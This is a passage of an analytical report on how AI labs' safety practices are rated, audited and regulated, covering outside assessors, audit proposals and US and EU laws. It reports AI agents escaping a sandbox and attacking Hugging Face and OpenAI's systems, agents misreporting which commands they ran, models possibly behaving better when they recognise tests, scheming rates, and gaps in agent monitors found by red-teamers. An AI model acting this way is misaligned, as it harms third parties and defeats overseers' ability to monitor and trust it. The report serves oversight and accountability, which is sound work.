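| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

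The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes, challenges and checks decisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. This supports Robinson's first proposal. A company can appoint a senior risk officer without a breakthrough in alignment, but the median score on that criterion was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% on internal audit.

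Risk culture is one of six parts of the governance score, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The researchers scored companies' written commitments, and they warn that practice may differ. The risk culture score therefore reflects what a company has promised about its culture rather than how its staff behave, so a lab with excellent habits but few written commitments would score badly.

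The study is more informative about whether anyone could hold a company to its commitments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, a serious omission because several of the labs' recent errors were ones nobody had thought to look for.

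### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a broader rating. In the Summer 2026 edition of its Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

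No company scored above a C+ overall. Of the six areas, governance and accountability is the most relevant to safety culture, because one of its four indicators is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns. In that area, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The institute admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. It relies mainly on public information and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also sent the companies a survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models.

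Openness helps a company's grade because information sharing is one of the six graded areas. Leaving that area out lowers the averages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but doesn't change their order. Openness may still affect the grades in the other five areas, because the experts needed public documents to grade those too.

Anthropic came first in both ratings, but the ratings aren't fully independent of each other. The Index's section on safety frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work. Both ratings also favour companies that put a lot in writing, as Anthropic does.

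The experts' comments are often more useful than the grades because the experts point to specific weaknesses that a company could fix and an outsider could recheck six months later. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

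### Whether higher-rated companies make fewer errors

If the ratings measured safety culture well, higher-rated companies should make fewer or milder errors. The published record shows no such pattern.

| Company | Overall Index score (maximum 4.3) | Main errors made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Graded reasoning in several models, biological classifiers off for 11 months, three organisations breached during tests |
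| OpenAI | 2.28 | Flattering GPT-4o, graded reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | A breach during a contractor's test |
| Meta | 1.32 | A breach during a contractor's test |
| xAI | 0.65 | Two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions |

Disclosure raises a company's rating and also makes its errors visible, so the table doesn't show that the ratings are useless or backwards.

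Comparing the severity of incidents instead of their number helps somewhat, because an error that damages another company is harder to hide. The most serious incident in the table was OpenAI's, and OpenAI ranks second. But the harm a single error does depends partly on luck, as OpenAI's much milder escape in September showed.

Five companies are also too few to distinguish a real but moderate relationship between ratings and error rates from chance, even with a perfect measure of error rates. If the ratings were worthless, there would still be about a 4% chance (5 in 120) of the companies falling in the predicted order with at most one neighbouring pair swapped, so only a nearly perfect match would be convincing.

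Two failures provide a small test of the Index's ratings. The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its reviewers had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Readers could not have anticipated the attack from that ranking. However, one of the reviewers' four main recommendations to OpenAI was to evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. The model in the attack was a research prototype under test, so the recommendation doesn't match the failure exactly, but both involved internal use of models. The reviewers gave no such warning about Anthropic's classifiers. They couldn't have known that the classifiers had been off until April, since Anthropic disclosed this in August.

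### How long an internal rule lasts

A lab can change its own rules, so their value depends on whether it keeps them under commercial pressure. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes the replacement as "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do.

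The condition suggests that Anthropic's main concern is competition. A lab that stops alone may lose its lead to less careful companies, leaving the public with much the same risk and the careful lab with less influence. This argument is serious, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge, and a pledge is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. When labs' rules depend on what competitors do, one lab relaxing its rule can lead the others to relax theirs. If four labs each had a 10% chance a year of relaxing a rule for their own reasons, and none reacted to the others, each rule would have a 90% chance of surviving the year. If every lab relaxed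 its rule as soon as any other did, that chance would fall to about 66% (0.9^4), and in the remaining cases all four rules would be relaxed.

Barkett and colleagues proposed that policy changes that follow competition and use more permissive language are a sign of drift. The removal of the pledge fits that description. But Anthropic's framework still has strengths that the Index reviewers recognised, including external reviews of its risk reports and a senior officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic revealed the disabled classifiers and corrected its earlier risk rating in one of those risk reports. The company has therefore weakened a rule for limiting harm while keeping, and to some extent using, its rules for disclosing it.

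A lab may still stop after dropping a written pledge to do so. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026, six months after it dropped its pledge. But outsiders can no longer predict when it will stop, or say that it has broken its word if it doesn't.

Anthropic at least changed its rule in public. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the team that Leike co-led, but according to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew, the team received about 1% to 2%. Comparing OpenAI's published commitments from one year to the next would not have revealed the shortfall. Finding it required records of how the company used its computers, or staff who were willing to talk.

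## What outside assessors of AI labs have found and what they could see

Outside assessors can sometimes obtain a lab's records and talk to its staff. A few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, do most of this work at AI labs. A lab's own staff know its systems better than outsiders do and can examine far more of them, but they work for the company whose claims they are checking. Outsiders have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, though how much less depends on who pays them, who controls what they publish and how much they want the lab to invite them back. They also need to start early enough for their findings to change what the lab does.

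### Questions that made a company look again

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models took on their own. Anthropic describes the report as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety framework. The company published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

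METR received a draft on 20 August, including the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. It also received the internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then listed the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or correct each one.

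Several items concerned the training of the model's chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

METR had to rely on Anthropic's staff to search the training records, and the staff apparently hadn't looked closely until someone doubted their answer. A general auditor without METR's familiarity with alignment might never have asked.

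METR also disputed some of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that a model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple bad motive, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning such motives. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4's ability to recognise tests hadn't distorted the results. It also said Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of tasks such as poisoning a future model's training data. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

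That agreement rests partly on trust. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before it finished. Even if one employee in five had known that an answer was misleading, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing them.

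A company also can't reveal what it doesn't know. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic gave it five passages withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. In April Anthropic disclosed the larger scoring error, which had affected that model too. If the staff hadn't found the error by March, METR couldn't have learned of it by asking them.

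### Faults that outsiders found by attacking

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outside testers. One example is the 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two new security flaws but first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them harmless. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself and got past the protections about half the time. It included specialists in both conventional security and AI agents, which helped it see that the flaws and the attack could be combined.

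Early in 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that he found several new weaknesses, although none severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. That summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise lasting about three weeks. They also found new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

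CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that researchers estimated only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. However well the monitor worked, it could not cover the remaining 6% to 25%. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers worked, but they had the same kind of gap because they didn't run everywhere.

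Insiders have made most of the discoveries that required a search of everything the company had done.

| Finding | Who made it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | Anthropic, after METR asked | A specialist's question and a search of internal records |
| Weaknesses in agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Weeks of deliberate attacks, with help from staff |
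| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access and two kinds of expertise |
| Graded reasoning in OpenAI's past training | OpenAI | An automatic scan of old training runs |
| Disabled biological classifiers | Apparently Anthropic | Knowledge of every platform where the models ran |

An outsider with the right access could have made the last two discoveries, but would first have needed to learn how the company stores its training runs and where its models operate, which could take months. A lab's engineers already know these things, but the eleven-month gap shows that they may not think to check them.

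### Evidence that depends on trusting the company

Redwood Research could not judge some important claims in the draft of OpenAI's analysis of reasoning it had accidentally graded, because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions, which improved the analysis for every reader before Redwood's review appeared.

The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. OpenAI had ruled out a large effect on the scores but not a small one. Two scorers that can't read a model's reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed the result 1% of the time, that effect would be indistinguishable from the ordinary disagreement between scorers.

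A small effect could still matter because labs do so much training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the faulty scorers handled 1.5% of them and reacted to the reasoning 1% of the time, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the reasoning.

The reviewer also describes how OpenAI's tests could miss serious damage. A model's reasoning might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the scorer might penalize only those. That would be about 15 attempts per million (Redwood's post gives 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Training could then remove those mentions but leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, so OpenAI's monitorability score wouldn't move. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's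 staff thought this particular scenario unlikely but said they couldn't share their reasons.

The reviewer found the analysis very reasonable for a reader who assumes that the missing details support OpenAI, somewhat weaker for one who ignores every claim without published evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively. The most important missing fact was the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Without it, outsiders can't compare the accident with published research on how much training it takes to damage a model's reasoning.

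An assessor could see that figure in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the assessor instead of OpenAI, which would be an improvement if the assessor were independent enough to publish conclusions the company disliked.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the parties agreed terms on 29 July 2026. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had about 1,300, most from a broader search for agents that had used the message board.

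The extra time allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a shared project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They also checked whether OpenAI had given them a complete record by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, this tested the record directly instead of relying on the company's description of it.

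The investigators still had much less access than OpenAI's staff. They couldn't search the company's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They spoke to nine researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't notice the agents lying but couldn't rule it out. Using another company's model would have avoided this particular risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts.

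The agreed scope was a more serious limit. OpenAI formally set the dates at 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the material came from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. It left out the message boards in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident.

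The investigators could correct OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked, but they couldn't examine the decision to let a test continue on 27 June, even though that date fell within the formal window.

A narrow review can sound more reassuring than it is. In May 2026, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the automation of AI research (METR, 2026). The report had overlooked the contractor platforms where the biological classifiers were off, but METR had no reason to look for them while reviewing that section. Anthropic could truthfully say that outsiders had reviewed part of its report, but a hurried reader might forget that the review was only partial.

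### Who controls the findings

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of its scope and terms. Their private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. The investigators kept the right to say whether the removals had affected anything important, and they stated that none had, except where noted.

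METR and Redwood had weaker rights in the monitoring exercise that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that the assessors couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors hadn't verified the repairs. Verification would have been worthwhile, since OpenAI's August repairs failed a real test in September.

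METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the final report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

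METR let each company leave the study silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. A company with bad results would have the most reason to leave, so this rule could make the industry look safer than it is.

METR refuses payment but still faces pressure to please labs, because it needs access to do its work. It admits that this affected its judgment about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the pressure counts in their favour. But a lab's competitors, customers and regulators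 might have wanted the comparisons that METR avoided.

### Too little time before release

Outsiders who test a model before release could prevent harm, but they often have to rush. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its flagship model, Astra. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and had to reduce what it tested. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

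Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said they accept such terms because the companies have "all the bargaining power". Each extra day of testing makes it harder for a lab to launch before a rival. An evaluator who refuses the terms loses the chance to test.

Slower reviews can be more thorough but come too late to affect the launch. METR's review of the Opus 4 report took about ten weeks and appeared five months after Anthropic released the model. The report can also change during a review. METR (2026) received versions of the Opus 4.6 report from 11 February and 3 March, and Anthropic had not yet updated the public version when METR published its opinion on 12 March.

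A lab's staff can check a new training run on the day it starts and repeat the check whenever someone changes the code. An outside assessor can do the same only by working inside the lab or by running automatic checks on its systems.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent assessors work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said they would see some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

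| Assessor | Task | Access | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
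| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and approved researchers | Six weeks, with no public results on models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training and correcting faults by analysing models' inner workings | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

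Apollo's terms give it some independence from OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Goodfire's role looks less independent, because its main audience is the company it is assessing. thezvi thinks the role resembles contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

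Critics objected mostly that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that no assessor can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to interview employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams.

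METR had proposed in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual task was narrower than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for its main safety claims. Labs also have a legitimate security concern, since an assessor could take trade secrets to a rival. But this is a better reason for making assessors use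 company laptops than for choosing whom they can talk to.

Rules about whom assessors can talk to matter because only a few people may know about a problem. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 staff, ten know about a serious fault. An assessor who interviews 20 people at random has about an 18% chance of meeting at least one of them. If each of the ten is 20% likely to approach the assessor unprompted, the chance that at least one does so is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone outside the approved list who approaches the team. If that requirement reduced each person's likelihood of coming forward from 20% to 2%, which is easy to imagine after the recent dismissals, the chance that at least one does so would fall to about 18%.

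Anthropic has promised its outside assessor more access than Apollo will have, but the assessor is less obviously independent. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to want them to look safe and may be less free to criticise than Apollo. NPR found that neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't answer NPR's request for comment.

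### A proposal for proper audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in which outside auditors would use confidential information to verify a lab's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can pass its tests and still run on a badly configured system. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the institute AVERI the same month to promote the system, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

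Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
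| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

A reader who distrusts OpenAI's analysis would need an assessment close to AAL-4. OpenAI's November programme gives assessors more information than ordinary model testing does, but each assessor has a narrow task, so the programme doesn't provide the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires.

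The proposal also suits the kinds of error labs have made. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as safety culture, return after a serious incident or major release, and use automatic checks to catch configuration changes between visits.

There aren't enough auditors to do this. Brundage and colleagues call for the number of audit providers to grow quickly without losing quality, and suggest that firms form consortia when no single firm has all the necessary skills. They also want an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. METR's workload in 2026 illustrates the shortage. It reviewed two Anthropic risk reports, attacked monitoring systems at two labs, assessed four companies' internal agents, investigated the Hugging Face incident and then joined OpenAI's November programme. Any blind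 spot METR has may therefore affect most of the outside scrutiny of these labs.

New auditors will be hard to find because many people with the right knowledge already work at the labs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, which would protect auditors' independence but shrink the pool further. Some contributors to their proposal work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if labs adopted it. These contributors also know better than most what labs currently refuse to show outsiders.

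### What a good test result can't show

More access would not solve every problem, because researchers don't know how well test results predict how a model will behave outside the tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Such groups can be among the most dangerous systems, since agents working together at OpenAI caused the most serious known incident.

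Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Robinson warned. In work with Apollo, OpenAI trained its model o3 to consider rules against deception before acting. The share of test cases in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted important information fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected the results. For example, the measured rate would also be 0.4% if the trained model recognised nine tests in ten, never withheld or distorted information in those, and did so in 4% of the cases it took for real. The true improvement would then be about threefold instead of thirtyfold.

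METR raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's 2025 report. Anthropic cited trials in which auditors had found faults that researchers deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials gave little evidence of whether auditors would find a rare or subtle one.

Even complete records can mislead assessors. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious, but more careful deception would have been harder to spot. Assessors may therefore need a second record that the agents can't alter.

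Evaluators can keep a test's questions secret so that they don't leak into a lab's training data. MINT Research describes one such evaluation, in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that existing tests provide fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue very long-term goals. That is reassuring, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did great damage in pursuit of a short-term goal.

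These difficulties affect tests of a model's behaviour much more than checks of a lab's own safeguards. Outsiders could carry out those checks now, but thezvi points out that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR's proposed second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would come closest, but by November METR and OpenAI had not agreed what it would cover.

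## Laws, voluntary accords and lawsuits as external standards

The outside assessments of 2025 and 2026 took place because the labs agreed to them, usually on terms the labs had helped to write. Legislatures can set rules without the labs' agreement, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on how developers of the most capable models manage risk. California is also using older, more general laws to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

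| Rule | What a large developer has to do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | State officials | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
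| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | State officials, and an auditor the developer hires | Same as New York | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
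| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The outside auditor | None | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a documented system for managing AI risks | A certification firm the company hires | Loss of the certificate | Voluntary, published in 2023 |

### Written promises

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53's structure.

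These laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without supervision. The laws therefore hardly apply to most of the errors in labs' own post-mortems, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o and the bugs that made Claude's answers worse.

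A safety framework mainly has to describe what the lab does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects for it to cover, including how the lab protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers. The lab chooses its own approach to each. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) is slightly more demanding because it requires a description "in detail".

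A lab also has to do what its framework promises. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists a failure to do so among the violations that New York's attorney general can take to court, and California and Illinois have the same provision. This is a real improvement, because before 2026 a lab could break its own policy and face nothing worse than criticism. But it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to promise less. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, and Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most frameworks even before a broken promise could cost a company money.

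A lab can also change its promise. Illinois will require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that rule, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause as long as it explained why.

### Tests and audits

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models as well as describe their policies. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, whereas the three states rely on fines.

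Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers that follow its safety and security chapter bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The code is the only one of these rules that addresses safety culture by name. Its listed signs of a healthy culture include leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Those surveys would measure safety climate, but a lab could run them itself and would have an incentive to get favorable answers.

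Illinois requires a yearly audit that has no counterpart in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the earlier laws generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks, and Illinois adds independent verification.

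The auditor has to report whether the lab has "substantially complied" with its duties, explain any serious departures and assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. A lab with a good framework and a powerless safety team could fail on this point, so this requirement comes closer to examining culture than anything else in the American laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. To protect its secrets, the lab can make the auditor read the documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

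The auditor still judges the lab largely against the lab's own framework. An auditor would have had a clear reason to look for Anthropic's disabled classifiers only if the company's framework had promised to run them on the contractors' platforms.

Illinois's law also changes few of the auditor's incentives. It bars the lab and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. Anthropic might therefore have trouble using Accenture, depending on how the courts read "financial interest". Otherwise the arrangement resembles Gujarat's before the reform. The lab picks and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the following year, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's checks. Gujarat at least made plants change auditors after three years, which Illinois doesn't require of labs. The state could fix some of this fairly cheaply, since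 its emergency management agency can already charge large developers for administering the law. Legislators could use the same fees to pay auditors from a central fund and to recheck some of their findings.

A yearly audit is also better at catching long-lasting errors than brief ones. If an auditor checks only the current state of things on one random day each year, the chance that a given fault is present that day is the number of days it lasts divided by 365.

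| Error | How long it lasted | Chance it was present on the audit day |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | 5 days | 1% |
| Longest of Claude's quality faults | 44 days | 12% |
| Disabled biological classifiers | 11 months | 92% |

An auditor who read old records would do better than this, but could report a five-day error only long after it ended. The yearly visit is most useful for finding long-lasting faults that users can't see.

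### Voluntary standards

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Nobody can enforce the accord directly, but if the companies keep to it, they will have outside auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must write a policy, assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the failings it finds. A certification firm then checks that the company does these things. This could help a lab that has no routine for following up problems. But the standard doesn't set a level of safety that a model must meet, and the company chooses and pays the certifier, as the owners of the Karachi factory did.

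A voluntary promise can still cost a company money if the company misleads people about keeping it, because general consumer law prohibits deceptive claims. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on this idea.

The fines in the state laws may do little to deter a large lab. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest that faces the full set of duties, takes in $1 million every 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. If a lab mainly fears bad publicity or losing customers, the size of the fine matters less, and most of the pressure comes from disclosure.

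### Why California's law did not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. It required OpenAI to publish a framework and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack didn't qualify, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill people or do catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

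The first reason explains most of the gap. SB 53 defines the term twice, once for incident reports and once, in very similar words, for whistleblowers. The whistleblower version, on FindLaw (2026), has four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or damage to property
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
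- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

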